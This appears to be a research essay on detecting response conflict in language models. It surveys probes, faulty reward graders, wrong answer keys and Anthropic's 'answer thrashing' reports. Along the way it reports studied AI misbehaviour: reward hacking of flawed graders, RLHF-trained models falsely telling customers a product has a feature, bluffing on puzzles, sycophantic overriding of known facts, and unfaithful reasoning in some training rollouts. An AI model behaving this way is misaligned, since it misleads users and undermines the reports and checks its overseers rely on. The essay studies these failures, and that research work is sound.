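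In their study of 47 vision-language models, Wang and colleagues treat the number of weights as a counterpart to human processing time, because larger models resolve simple conflicts better, as people do when they have longer to respond. But the comparison is between different models, so it gives no way to measure conflict in one model on one problem.

Language models show conflict in their output probabilities. The simplest measure is the gap in probability between the two most probable answers. Another measure is entropy, −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the probability of each possible answer. Entropy is zero if one answer is certain and increases as the probability spreads across answers.

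| Probabilities for the geometry problem | Gap between top two | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 24 and 48 at 50% each | 0 | 1 bit |
| 24 at 90%, 48 at 10% | 0.80 | 0.47 bits |
| Four answers at 25% each | 0 | 2 bits |
| 24 at 50%, fifty others at 1% each | 0.49 | 3.8 bits |

The bottom row has by far the highest entropy, although no other answer there is nearly as likely as 24. The gap is therefore a better guide to whether a particular second answer is nearly as likely as the first. Neither number shows the cause of an even split, which could be a wrong answer key, two guesses at a hard problem, or wording that left it unclear whether the question was about a triangle or a parallelogram.

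When a model gives two answers similar probabilities, the usual reason is probably that it is simply uncertain. Hou and colleagues asked models two-choice questions and checked how well the probability of an answer predicted whether it was right. In the 41 models with enough usable data, a correct answer had a higher probability than an incorrect one about 76% of the time (chance would be 50%). When the models stated their confidence in words, it was higher for the correct answer only 57% of the time. A narrow gap in probability is therefore a reasonable warning that an answer may be wrong, whatever the reason.

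The measurement also has to come before the model states an answer, because once it has written "so the area is 24", its final line may be almost certain.

Researchers can look for competition inside the network by applying the model's final output step to the activations after each layer and checking which answer ranks higher. If 48 leads in the early layers and 24 overtakes it near the end, the model might have retrieved 48 and then suppressed it. Or the calculation might take that many layers to finish, with 48 leading until then because it is a common number. Intermediate layers also may not be readable this way, because training normally applies the output step only after the last layer.

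Extra reasoning is the closest equivalent to a person's delay in answering, but a model also writes more when a problem has more steps. *Diagnosing Knowledge Conflict in Multimodal Long-Chain Reasoning* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists average lengths for prompts that contain contradictions. One model wrote about 1,769 tokens when the image contradicted the text and 239 when the text contradicted the model's stored knowledge. Without lengths for similar prompts that contain no contradiction, we can't tell how much of either figure is due to conflict.

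### A control for plain uncertainty

Wang (2026), in *Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets*, adapts the psychologists' neutral items to language models by redefining words. One prompt defines "doctor" as "forest" and asks for a word related to "doctor". The right answer is "forest", but the ordinary meaning suggests "hospital". The neutral prompt defines a word with weaker associations, such as "class", as "forest" instead. The two candidate answers stay the same, so their probabilities are directly comparable:

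preference = log P(forest) − log P(hospital)

interference = preference in the neutral prompt − preference in the clashing prompt

In one small model, Gemma-2-2B-Instruct, the preference was 16.78 in the neutral prompt and 8.03 in the clashing one, using natural logarithms, so the interference was 8.75. "Forest" was about 19 million times as probable as "hospital" in the neutral prompt and about 3,000 times as probable in the clashing one. Because the model strongly favoured the right word in both prompts, accuracy would not reveal the interference, and the entropy calculated from these two words would be close to zero both times.

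Interference was positive on average in all 11 models. The means ranged from 1.31 to 2.71, which corresponds to dividing the odds by about 4 to 15. Interference tended to be larger when the model normally had a stronger preference for the distracting word, as expected if the old association was competing with the new one. This relationship did not appear for antonyms, such as when "small" was defined as "big".

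In tests with antonyms on five small models, Wang then tried to undo the interference by copying activations from the neutral prompt into the clashing one. Copying them at three places (the word being defined, its new meaning and the later question) restored between 92% and 106% of the lost preference. The words at two of those places differ between the prompts, which limits what the result shows, because copying their activations early in the network is close to swapping the words themselves.

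Wang also tried taking the activation for the new meaning from a different item. The distracting word still lost support, but the right answer lost much more than it had with the matching activation, and less of the preference for it came back, so weakening the distracting word was not enough to restore the right answer's lead.

An engineer would have difficulty finding the neutral prompt. Wang could replace "doctor" because the clash came from a single word. Training with a wrong answer key might lead a model to associate 48 with the wording of a whole problem, and changing that wording could change how hard the problem is.

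### When a prompt contradicts what a model knows

A prompt can also contradict a fact that the model learned in training. In 2021, Longpre and colleagues set out a framework for studying such conflicts, according to *Memory vs. Context?* (2026), and later researchers have tried to detect them from the model's activations.

In *That's Deprecated!*, Bae, Churchwell and colleagues (2025) tested Llama 3 models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. They asked each question on its own, recorded the answer, and asked again with a statement that contradicted that answer. The statement might be that a country had a different capital, for general knowledge questions, or that a function the model had just used was obsolete, for programming questions. They then trained a probe on each layer's activations to predict whether the model's new answer would follow its stored knowledge or the prompt.

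The probes worked well when trained and tested on the same subject, and they worked best in the later layers. Probes trained on general knowledge and tested on code had an accuracy close to 50% in most layers. Their accuracy peaked at 80.65% in the largest model, where layers 18 to 21 did best. So part of the signal seems to be general, but much of it is specific to the subject.

A more basic limitation is that every example contained a contradiction, so the probes learned to predict which answer the model would give, not whether there was a conflict. That prediction is of little use to an engineer who can already see the answer.

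Tang and colleagues come closer to detecting conflict itself. They collected more than 7,500 reasoning texts from three models that handle both images and text, and trained probes to judge, token by token, whether the model was relying on incompatible facts. They distinguish a contradiction in the input from one that becomes active during the reasoning, which happened in 78 to 90% of cases, depending on the model. The signal was strongest in the middle to late layers, and the probes' AUC was 93 to 99%. (AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen conflict token scores higher than a randomly chosen ordinary one.)

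These figures make the probe look better than it would be in use. Tang and colleagues report errors for one setting, at which the probe missed 46.6% of conflict tokens and wrongly flagged 11.3% of the others. If 5% of tokens involve conflict, roughly the share in their data, about four flags in five would be false. Adding up the flags over a whole text identified the type of contradiction much more reliably, but every prompt contained a contradiction, so this result doesn't show how often the method would raise a false alarm on a text without one.

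The labels are also a problem because a language model produced them by annotating the written reasoning. The probe may therefore partly detect that a model is writing about a discrepancy, which anyone could find by reading the text.

Changing a model's activations changes its answers, but works better in one direction than the other. Tang and colleagues reduced the frequency of conflict by up to 80%, but found it far easier to push a model towards the source it already favoured than towards the other. Teker and colleagues saw a similar imbalance in CLIP, where they could reliably shift its preferences along directions related to the word, but much less along those related to the ink colour. Bae and colleagues improved steering over a random baseline by at most 12.6%.

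Researchers have also looked for fixed components that favour either the answer a model learned in training or the one in its prompt. Earlier work had labelled some attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between tokens, as "memory heads" or "context heads". *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models* (2025) reports that half of the most influential context heads had the opposite effect when the contradiction took a different form. This makes it unlikely that a transformer has a single, stable place to look for conflict, like the one some psychologists propose the brain has in the anterior cingulate.

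Even a clear signal may have no influence on the answer. In *On Reasoning Correctness Directions*, Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026) trained a very small model on arithmetic puzzles. They could predict from its activations whether an attempt would succeed, with an AUC of about 0.94 by the end of the attempt. Yet none of the directions they found consistently improved the model's reasoning when they pushed the activations along them. An engineer could still use such a signal as a warning.

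Unlike all these prompts, a wrong answer key would leave both answers in the model's memory. *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026) studies that situation with conflicting facts. It uses the layer-by-layer readout to find where a model represents those facts. It then copies activations within the model, and between the model and a clean version, to test which parts affect the answer. Engineers who suspect a faulty reward may already have a clean version if they saved a copy of the model before training on that reward.

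## Does a model still hold the right answer after reward has taught it a wrong one?

The conflict hypothesis depends on the model keeping the right answer through training. One way to check this is to train a model with a faulty grader and then test what it can still do.

Egashira and colleagues did this in experiments on decimal arithmetic, where a program can always compute the true answer. Some of their graders flipped verdicts at random. Others made systematic errors that depended on the question or the output, so the model could learn to trigger false positives and avoid false negatives. One such grader accepted wrong answers close enough to the right one. About 50 steps into a 500-step run, the grader was accepting nearly every wrong answer the model gave.

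After training, each model made 16 attempts at each of 500 new sums. The table shows results for the smaller of the two main models, Qwen3-1.7B.

| Grading during training | Right on a single attempt | Right at least once in 16 |
|---|---|---|
| None (the model before training) | 20.6% | 86.2% |
| Correct | 85.6% | 91.0% |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 89.2% |
| Rejects half of right answers at random | 84.1% | 89.4% |
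| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 87.4% |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 90.0% |
| Accepts anything containing "python" | 0.6% | 4.0% |

Random errors did little lasting harm. The "Certainly" model solved far fewer sums than the correctly graded one on a single attempt, but almost as many when given 16. It could still do the arithmetic, but less reliably. The "python" model solved only 4% of the sums in 16 attempts, down from 86% before training.

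To explain why some triggers do much more damage than others, Egashira and colleagues calculated a pattern's "conditional advantage", the average advantage that outputs containing the pattern would get from a perfect grader. A negative value means those outputs are worse than average. They then trained the larger model, OLMo3-7B, with dozens of graders that each rewarded a different short phrase. Rewarding common phrases with a negative value led to collapse, while rewarding those with a positive value only limited the improvement. The phrase "reason step by" appeared in 12.8% of outputs at the start, and rewarding it taught the model to repeat its prompt repeatedly, and final accuracy was 2%. "Let me verify" had nearly the same conditional advantage but appeared in only 5.9% of outputs. It disappeared during training, and accuracy reached 89%.

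False negatives were less harmful even in an extreme case. When a grader rejected every answer in English, Qwen learned to answer in Chinese and kept improving at arithmetic.

### Three possible fates of the right answer

Suppose a model answers 48 to the geometry problem after training. It may still work out 24 but have learned to replace it with 48 in a later step. Training may instead have overwritten the right answer, leaving the model with a wrong rule for areas or no working method. Or the model may have memorised 48 for this one prompt while its general skill stayed intact. These possibilities would lead to different results in further tests.

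| Test | Overridden | Overwritten | Memorised for one prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same triangle, new wording | 24, if the new wording removes the pressure to say 48 | 48 or another wrong answer | 24 |
| Other triangles | Wrong wherever the same pressure applies | Wrong | Right |
| Probe for the right answer, familiar wording | Finds 24 | Does not find 24 | Finds 24 only if the model still calculates |
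| Suppressing whatever produces 48 | 24 returns | 24 does not return | 24 returns if the model then calculates |

A model that has memorised 48 is presumably more likely to calculate 24 as well if it reasons in writing before answering, and so more likely to show a conflict.

The "python" model is the most likely case of overwriting, because even 16 attempts almost never produced a right answer. But it may still have the skill, since it was inventing results instead of calculating them. When the grader accepted "python" only 80% of the time, Qwen's accuracy also collapsed at first but began to recover after about 100 steps. Either the skill was still there, or the model relearned it from the rewards for correct answers. Having the collapsed model add the numbers without writing code would help show which explanation is right.

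### Wrong answer keys

A wrong key usually applies to a single problem, so one would expect the model to memorise it. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) tested keys much like the one in the geometry problem, by replacing right answers with the wrong answer that the model gave most often. When a Llama model was trained on maths problems, its reward rose almost identically however many of the keys were wrong. It had learned the planted answers nearly as fast as the right ones, which the paper takes as evidence of memorisation. But its results on new problems got worse once half the keys were wrong. A Qwen model tolerated up to 70% wrong keys in maths and science, but on graph problems it also got worse at 50%.

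Training can at first make the right answer more common, even on problems whose answer keys are wrong. In *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base on maths problems, half of which had wrong keys, and tracked the model's most common answer to each. Early in training, the accuracy of these answers rose at a similar rate for both halves. Later, accuracy kept improving on the problems with correct keys and lagged behind on the others.

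Their explanation is that all the problems share the same weights, so an update that improves the model's calculation on one problem also helps it on others. In their analysis, the right answer keeps gaining on the wrong one as long as

ρ < γG₁ ÷ (γG₁ + G₂)

Here ρ is the share of wrong keys, G₁ and G₂ are the average sizes of the advantages on problems with correct and wrong keys, and γ measures how much an update on one problem helps another. If the advantages are equally large and γ is 0.5, the limit on ρ is one third. The result assumes that the model prefers the right answer at the start and that γ is positive. In the geometry problem, the answer 24 could therefore become more common at first even though the key lists 48, provided the model is also learning from enough similar problems with correct keys.

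Training on wrong answer keys still harms a model, and some earlier research understated the harm. In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) rechecked a dataset whose answers were supposed to be entirely wrong and found that at least 16% were right. They removed these and trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the remaining 12,769 problems. It scored 8.5 to 10% lower on maths tests than the same model trained on correct keys, and no better than when the reward only checked that an answer was in a box. On a single attempt, it still did better than before training. Given several attempts, it did up to 6.1% worse than before training, so the range of problems it could solve had shrunk a little. Training had therefore overwritten some of the model's ability, but far less than in the "python" run, even though every key was wrong.

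Answer keys made of random whole numbers between 1 and 1,000 did more damage than these plausible mistakes, lowering the model's accuracy to 6.7 to 27.8% below its starting level. This is surprising, since a key has no effect until the model produces the listed answer. One possible reason is that a model can sometimes guess the listed number. Zhu and Kang used groups of 16 rollouts, and by the formula for right-or-wrong grading, a single lucky guess in a group would get an advantage of √15, or about 3.9. Over thousands of problems, this could teach the model to guess. When Yang and colleagues instead replaced half the keys with wrong answers that the model was very unlikely to write, average accuracy still rose from 24.8% to 36.1%.

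Human mistakes in training data can also make a model perform worse. Zhu and Kang checked 600 examples from a collection of database queries written by people, and corrected the 372 that contained errors. Across five models, training on the original examples gave results 5 to 12% worse than training on the corrected ones.

When wrong keys are scattered through the training data, the model seems to memorise them and lose some general skill. Claude Opus 4.6's trouble with 24 and 48 may be an example of this. The evidence comes mostly from accuracy and reward curves, though. Rewording the wrongly keyed problems and checking whether the right answers come back would test this more directly.

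### Truth inside the model, before and after training

The result is different when training repeatedly rewards the same kind of false statement. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) does this if people give high ratings to answers that please them. In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied Llama models as shopping assistants, before and after RLHF that rewarded user satisfaction. A user wanted a product with a certain feature, and the model's instructions indicated that the cheapest product had it, lacked it, or might have it.

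When the product lacked the feature, Llama-3-8B claimed that it had it 11.8% of the time before RLHF and 67.9% afterwards. When the model had no information about the feature, such claims rose from 20.9% to 84.5%. To estimate what the model "believed", Liang and colleagues asked it a separate multiple-choice question about the product and recorded the probability it gave to each answer. Their "Bullshit Index" compares the two:

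index = 1 − |correlation between estimated belief and stated claim|

The index is near 0 when the model's claims depend closely on its estimated beliefs and near 1 when they hardly do. The index rose by 0.285 after RLHF. Liang and colleagues conclude that the model had mainly become uncommitted to reporting the truth, rather than confused about it.

The index alone can't establish that the model still holds the right answer. If a model makes nearly the same claim every time, there is little room for a correlation between its claims and its beliefs, whether or not those beliefs are accurate. The estimated belief is also an output of the model, given in answer to a different question. When the product lacked the feature, the model could read that in its instructions, so the experiment doesn't test whether a learned fact survives. It does suggest that a reward can change what a model tells a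 customer more than it changes the model's answer to a more direct question.

*Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) examines the internals of a model that was rewarded for bluffing. Qwen2.5-3B was given small logic puzzles and asked whether a goal followed from a set of facts and rules. A bluff, which meant answering "derivable" without a valid proof, received a fixed reward. Answering "underivable" was rewarded only if the model also correctly listed everything that did follow, which it did 77% of the time before this training. At that rate, bluffing earned more reward on average if the reward for a correct list was less than about 1.3 times the reward for a bluff (1 ÷ 0.77).

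The model began by answering about 99% of the underivable puzzles honestly. In ten training runs, that share fell to 20% or less. Bottman and Oblomkov had fitted a probe before training to tell derivable puzzles from underivable ones, and it still had an AUC between 0.92 and 0.99 when they applied it unchanged to the ten trained models. The puzzles came in pairs that differed by a single item in one rule, so the probe could not have relied on something as simple as length.

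However, the scores of the underivable puzzles had shifted. With its original cutoff, the probe now classified 55 to 98% of them as derivable, as the model did. This is possibly because the truth and the answer the model was about to give almost always agreed before the training, so the probe never had to separate them. Its direction may carry information about both. The planned answer alone can't explain the high AUC, though, since these models answered "derivable" to nearly everything, so some information about the truth must have survived. But an engineer who kept the original cutoff would often have concluded that the model believed its wrong answers.

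Ordinary training may leave a model's representation of truth almost unchanged. In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) computed a "truthfulness direction" in Llama-3.1-8B by subtracting the average activation for false statements from the average for true ones. They did this before and after post-training, the stage that turns a model trained on plain text into an assistant. On statements about which country a city is in, a probe from the earlier model was 95.9% accurate on the later model, compared with 94.7% for the later model's own probe. But the post-training presumably didn't reward false statements about cities, so this result doesn't show whether the representation would stay stable under a faulty reward.

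The results are less stable for sycophancy, which means agreeing with a user at the expense of the truth. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) asked models science and maths questions, then asked again with a user who claimed expertise and stated an answer. They tested whether probes trained on ordinary true and false statements could detect the cases where the model switched to the user's answer. After post-training, the probes' AUC fell from 0.74 to 0.62 for Llama-70B and from 0.74 to 0.59 for the 8B model. But a probe trained on several kinds of truth and lying together worked well on all of them, including sycophancy, so the information was still in the activations, in a form the other probes missed.

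When an old probe fails, the model may still hold the right answer. Bottman and Oblomkov cite a 2026 study by Nabi in which GRPO rotated the direction that a probe relied on, but a newly fitted probe was as accurate as the old one had been. Fitting a new probe solves that problem but weakens the test, because the new probe may pick up clues in the question that the model never used to judge the answer.

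### Does the model use what a probe reads?

The standard objection to probes is that they can detect a property the model doesn't use. To test whether the model uses it, researchers can change the activations and see whether the output changes. They can shift the activations along a direction, remove the direction, switch off components of the model, or copy activations from one prompt into another.

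The objection is sometimes right. Ying and colleagues found directions that separated truth from falsehood across many subjects, but shifting the model's activations along one of these general directions made its answers slightly worse. Shifting them along directions specific to one subject raised its confidence in correct answers. A probe that works across subjects may therefore detect truth well and still reveal little about how the model chooses an answer.

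Du and colleagues had more success with simple statements. They scored each push from 0 (no change) to 1 (a complete reversal of the model's judgement of true and false). Across six sets of statements, pushing the later model along the direction from before post-training scored between 0.66 and 0.90, about the same as pushing it along its own direction. The model therefore still used a representation of truth that it had before post-training, at least for these judgements.

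*When Truth Is Overridden* (2025) studied sycophancy by combining a layer-by-layer readout with copied activations. When a user stated a wrong opinion, the model's preference shifted towards it in the late layers, and the internal representations then diverged more deeply. The paper describes this as an override of learned knowledge. Opinions beginning "I believe" had more effect than those beginning "They believe". A user's claim to be an expert made almost no difference.

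Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, traced the override to particular attention heads. In 12 models from five companies, Pandey measured how much each head's output changed between true and false statements, and between prompts in which the user held a right or a wrong belief. Typically, about two-thirds of the heads that responded most strongly in one test also did so in the other. When Pandey switched off these shared heads in Gemma-2-2B, the model agreed with false beliefs 81% of the time, up from 28%, so the heads had evidently helped it resist a user who was wrong. Its accuracy at judging statements on their own barely changed, from 69% to 70%.

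The result is less clear in some of the other models. In Qwen3-8B, accuracy was 50% both before and after Pandey switched off the heads, but guessing would also give 50%, so the test could not have shown a loss. In models with 70 billion weights, switching off the shared heads no longer showed that the model needed them, perhaps because other heads could take over. But removing the sycophancy direction from Llama-3.3-70B made it agree with false beliefs 27 percentage points more often.

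Pandey also compared models before and after further training, most of which made them less sycophantic. Between Llama-3.1-70B and Llama-3.3-70B, the rate of agreement with false beliefs fell from 39% to 3.5%, while the number of shared heads among the top 72 fell from 57 to 51. A faulty reward would make a model more sycophantic, so a more relevant comparison is between Mistral-7B and Zephyr-7B, a version of it trained further on preferences between answers. Sycophancy rose 3.6-fold, but the correlation between the heads' importance in the two tests stayed at about 0.85, so there was no obvious loss of the components that respond to errors.

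All of this applies only to questions that have a factual answer. When models agreed with opinions on contested questions, many of the same attention heads were involved, but their output pointed in a direction almost unrelated to factual correctness. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) found that agreement about facts and agreement about opinions had a more unified representation in Gemma-3-12B and more distinct ones in Llama-3.1-8B. A probe for overridden facts could easily miss the effect of a reward that teaches a model to flatter people's tastes.

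When rewards favor pleasing people or making claims nobody checks, the evidence best supports the view that the model keeps the right answer but overrides it. That evidence comes from two separate kinds of study. Bottman and Oblomkov followed a model through training that rewarded false claims, but they only read its activations. The experiments that changed activations mostly studied pressure from a user within a single prompt. Two other 2026 studies that Bottman and Oblomkov cite, by Tan and colleagues and by Le and colleagues, come closer to combining the two approaches. They found that editing activations could restore an ability that a model deliberately withheld because of a prompt or further training.

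## What does answer thrashing in Claude models show?

The most direct evidence that a wrong reward can produce a visible conflict comes from Anthropic's reviews of its training runs. In a small number of rollouts, a Claude model repeatedly wrote one answer while insisting that it meant another. Anthropic calls this answer thrashing. It first attributed the behavior to wrong answer keys, then found cases that they didn't explain.

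### The triangle problem

The numbers 24 and 48 come from a real problem that asks for the area of a triangle XYZ. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 includes excerpts from one attempt at it. The correct answer is 24 cm², but the answer key was wrong, and training had rewarded the model more for answering 48.

The excerpts start near the end of the calculation, at the equation −½S = −12, where S is the area. Multiplying both sides by −2 gives S = 24, but the model writes S = 48, adds a check mark and comments that the result is interesting. It then multiplies −12 by −2, gets 24 and accepts that answer. On the next line, it gives 48 as its final answer.

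"I keep writing 48 by accident," the model continues. It corrects itself several times, sometimes in capital letters, but writes 48 again each time. It suggests that a demon has possessed it and proposes accepting 48 and moving on. Then it writes that it was joking and gives 24, followed by 48 again. Eventually it writes that it will type 48 because its fingers are possessed. In the last two lines, it correctly derives S = 24 and then gives the area as 48.

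The model could clearly do the arithmetic and write 24, since it got 24 both times it multiplied by −2 explicitly. But it put 48 both times it wrote a full statement of the area of triangle XYZ. So the trouble seems to have been concentrated in the sentence that states the result, which is also the part that a grader compares with the answer key. Rewarded attempts could differ in their reasoning, but all had to end in 48.

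The wrong answer is exactly double the right one, so a factor-of-two error could have produced it before the answer key had any influence. The attempt in the excerpts ends with the answer 48, which matches the key, so an update rule like GRPO could have reinforced the model's complaints along with the answer.

### What Anthropic found inside the model

Anthropic used an attribution graph to trace the model's "48" back to a feature it labels "say 48", which was already active in the problem statement. The wording of the problem therefore seems to have biased the model towards 48 before it had calculated anything.

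A second tool, called an activation oracle, gave a similar result. It is a language model trained to describe another model's activations in words. Anthropic applied it to a token in the problem statement, and its descriptions included "the standard answer is 48". Such descriptions need caution. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic warns that a related tool can hallucinate, and that its output shows which concepts the model associates with a situation, not what the model is reasoning about.

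Anthropic concludes that the model had memorised a wrong answer to this problem. The evidence is good, because the key, the feature and the oracle's description all point to the same number. The model could still work out the right answer, since it did so in the same attempt.

The analysis covers a single transcript and leaves open whether the two answers were active at the same time. Anthropic traced where 48 came from but does not report a similar trace for 24, or the probability of each number when the model wrote 48. It also does not report suppressing the "say 48" feature to see whether 24 would return, which would have tested the explanation more directly.

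### Thrashing without a wrong key

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 had described a similar episode three months earlier, before Anthropic used the term answer thrashing. A partly trained version of the model was answering a visual question with lettered options. It tried to answer F but kept writing E. It described F as "FOXTROT, the letter after E", gave its final answer as E, and asked what was wrong with itself. After more attempts, it wrote that it had a block about writing F, then settled on E and gave reasons for that answer.

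E was the expected answer, but Anthropic describes the question as ambiguous and the two options as similar. The model's preference for F therefore doesn't show that the answer key was wrong, since the question may have had two defensible answers and the grader accepted only one.

The same review of training data found a much more common pattern without the struggle. On roughly 1% of the STEM questions used in training, the model's reasoning was unfaithful or deceptive. In a typical case, it settled confidently on one answer and then gave another. Anthropic thinks the model most likely recognised the question and returned the correct answer, even though its reasoning had led to a different one. Cases in which the model noticed that the switch was strange were much rarer.

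If Anthropic's explanation is right, memory and reasoning can disagree because the reasoning is wrong and the answer key is right, so answer thrashing alone doesn't show that a key is bad. The disagreement also usually goes unmentioned in the model's output, so visible struggles are a small and probably unrepresentative sample of the cases in which a model gives a memorised answer over the one it reasoned to.

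By April 2026, Anthropic had revised its explanation. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview describes the same behaviour in varied situations, including when the model names variables in code. A wrong answer key is an unlikely cause there, because a grader that tests code normally checks what the code does, not what its variables are called. Anthropic suggests that the broader cause is memorisation of sequences, not only of answers. A model that has often seen one name in a certain context might keep producing it after deciding to use another.

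In most of these episodes, the model recovered and completed the task or gave the correct response. Occasionally it gave up and returned an empty result, such as a list with no items.

Anthropic estimates that thrashing occurred in about 0.01% of Mythos Preview's training transcripts. This is about 70% less often than in Opus 4.6, which implies a rate of about 0.03% for that model. Anthropic gives no reason for the drop. Fewer wrong answer keys could explain it, but so could other changes to the model or its training.

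Anthropic does not give the share of thrashing episodes that involved a wrong answer key. It wrote that the key was often wrong in Opus 4.6's episodes, but not always wrong in Mythos Preview's. An episode is therefore a good reason to check the answer key, but nobody outside the company can calculate how often checking would reveal an error.

Anthropic does not expect thrashing to occur at an appreciable rate in ordinary use. This is easy to believe for memorised answers to training problems, because few users will submit the same problem in the same words. The argument is weaker for variable names, which are as common in users' code as in training tasks. A better reason to expect few cases involving variable names is that the rate was low during training.

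### Panic, stubbornness and outrage

Anthropic also looked for internal signs of emotion during the episodes. In Opus 4.6, a sparse autoencoder feature related to panic and anxiety was active in cases of thrashing. Another feature, related to self-deprecating admissions of error, was active in many of them. It usually responds to text in which someone admits to misspeaking or mistyping, and the model was writing text much like this.

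The panic feature was also active in many long stretches of reasoning that expressed no distress. Anthropic estimates that it was meaningfully active in about 0.5% of training episodes. If thrashing occurred in about 0.03% of episodes, thrashing episodes would make up at most about 7% of those in which the feature was active.

Anthropic studied Mythos Preview using emotion vectors, which researchers obtain from stories about characters who feel a particular emotion, and averaged the model's activations over 40 episodes. Activation of negative emotion vectors rose sharply when the model first gave the wrong answer, stayed high while it struggled, and returned to normal when it recovered. The strongest were "stubborn", "obstinate" and "outraged". Positive ones, such as "safe", "content" and "calm", did the opposite.

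The rise coincides with the first mistake, so it looks more like a reaction to an error than a sign of competition beforehand. The timing resembles error-related negativity, a brain signal in people. But the human signal ends within a fraction of a second, whereas this one lasted as long as the thrashing did. The similar timing gives no reason to think that the two share a mechanism.

Part of the pattern may simply reflect the wording of the episodes. Anthropic cautions in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 that these emotion measurements respond to the surface meaning of a text as well as to its context. A passage in which the model expresses rage at its own typing would raise the measurement for "outraged" for that reason alone, and one in which it repeats the same mistake might well raise the one for "stubborn". Anthropic's description of thrashing includes expressions of anger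 and distress, so the 40 episodes presumably contained plenty of such text.

The sharp rise at the first wrong answer is harder to explain this way, because it should come before most of the angry words. It would help to compare thrashing with ordinary slips that a model corrects at once. If "outraged" also rises during those slips, it marks the discovery of a mistake, but if it rises only when the same wrong answer is about to return, it might be evidence about memorisation. Anthropic reports only the average for thrashing episodes, so readers can't make this comparison or tell how many individual episodes followed the pattern.

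### Indecision in later models

Anthropic's cards for Opus 4.8, Mythos 5 and Opus 5 have no heading for answer thrashing. In their accounts of the models' welfare during training, Anthropic tracks two related behaviours, sustained uncertainty and frustrated outbursts. It had also reported excessive uncertainty and open frustration in Opus 4.7.

In one transcript, Opus 4.8 is deciding which local network names to support in a coding task. It declares its decision final, reconsiders, adds a name, removes it and swears. Such episodes were more common early in Opus 4.8's training than in earlier models, and declined by the end. Anthropic had not penalised the model for expressing frustration or uncertainty, so it believes the episodes became rarer and were not merely hidden. This pattern would fit a conflict that peaks partway through learning and a model that was getting better at its tasks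 equally well.

Mythos 5 showed little of this uncertainty but many more outbursts. Anthropic writes that when it finds faults in its training process that cause such behaviour, it fixes them, but that it is still unsure of the root cause.

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (2026) defines sustained uncertainty as committing to an answer and then changing it at least ten times. The share of transcripts showing this never exceeded 4% during Opus 5's later training, but exceeded 10% early in the same stage for Opus 4.8. In one example, the model found two defensible answers to a probability problem, 1/3 and 2/5, and changed its mind 30 times before choosing.

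| Model | Competing responses | What Anthropic reports about the task | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, partly trained | F and E | Ambiguous question, E expected | E |
| Opus 4.6 | 24 and 48 | Wrong answer key | 48 |
| Mythos Preview | Numbers, variable names and other sequences | Key not always wrong | Usually recovers |
| Opus 4.8 | Two or three sets of network names | No fault mentioned | Settles after many reversals |
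| Opus 5 | 1/3 and 2/5 | Two defensible answers | Settles after 30 reversals |

In both the probability problem and the triangle problem, the model alternates between two numbers and expresses frustration. In the probability problem it is undecided, giving reasons for both answers and doubting which is right, while in the triangle problem it is thrashing, because it shows no lasting doubt about the mathematics and still writes the number its reasoning doesn't support. A program that only counted changes of answer would not distinguish the two, and since indecision appears to be at least a hundred times as common as thrashing, nearly everything it found would be indecision.

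Indecision may still help to find faulty tasks. The probability problem likely needs rewording, because a grader that accepts only one of two defensible answers will sometimes penalize sound reasoning. Three of the five rows in the table involve a definite fault or an ambiguity in the task. But Anthropic chose striking examples to publish, so this proportion doesn't show how common such flaws are in training data.

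### Why does the wrong answer keep coming back?

Anthropic attributes the thrashing on the triangle problem to a conflict between a memorised answer and reasoning done on the spot. This explanation fits the main facts well. The model kept returning to the number that training had rewarded, and a feature promoting that number was active before the model had begun to calculate.

It is less clear that this was response conflict in the psychologists' sense, which requires both responses to be active at the same time. Both 24 and 48 may have had a substantial probability when the model stated its answer. But the transcript would look the same if 48 was almost certain at that point and the conflict arose only afterwards, when the model processed its own text and detected that the answer contradicted its calculation.

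A simple calculation suggests why the second possibility deserves attention. Suppose that each time the model states its answer, it writes 48 with probability p and 24 otherwise, regardless of what happened before. The average number of 48s before the first 24 is then p ÷ (1 − p), which is 1 if p is 50% and 9 if p is 90%. But under the conflict formula from psychology, conflict is greatest at an even split and much lower at 90% against 10%. The longest episodes could therefore come from cases where one response clearly dominates and there is little conflict.

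The attempts are unlikely to be independent, though. Language models tend to continue patterns already in their text, and every new 48 adds to the pattern. To find out how much 24 and 48 competed, Anthropic would need to look up their probabilities at each place where the model stated its answer, especially the first.

Another explanation is that the episode began with a sampling accident. Random sampling sometimes produces an unlikely token. Once "48" is in the text, the model has to continue from it, and a remark about writing the wrong number by accident is a natural continuation. Each repetition of "48" could then make another more likely.

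A random slip doesn't explain why the number matched the incorrect answer key, or why the "say 48" feature was active in the problem statement. It may better explain some of the episodes over variable names, where Anthropic has published less evidence about the cause. The model's own explanations are poor evidence. It mentions an accident, a demon and its fingers, and Opus 4.5 mentions a block about writing F. Neither model suggests in these published excerpts that a reward had taught it the other answer. An engineer can tell from the text that something is wrong with a response, but has to check the answer key to find out what.

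Imitation of human writing probably accounts for much of the style. Claude has no fingers that could be possessed and can't take a breath, but people write this way when they complain about their typing, and models learn from text that includes such complaints. Imitation would explain the capital letters and the jokes, but it wouldn't by itself explain why 48 appeared.

It might, however, explain why the episode lasted so long. After several lines about someone who cannot stop writing 48, the most fitting next line is another failure. The model would then be continuing a comic story, and some of the later 48s would come from that instead of the memorised answer. Researchers could test this by cutting the transcript just before the first complaint and generating many new continuations, then doing the same from a later point. If 48 is much more common after the complaints than before, the complaints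 are helping to sustain the error.

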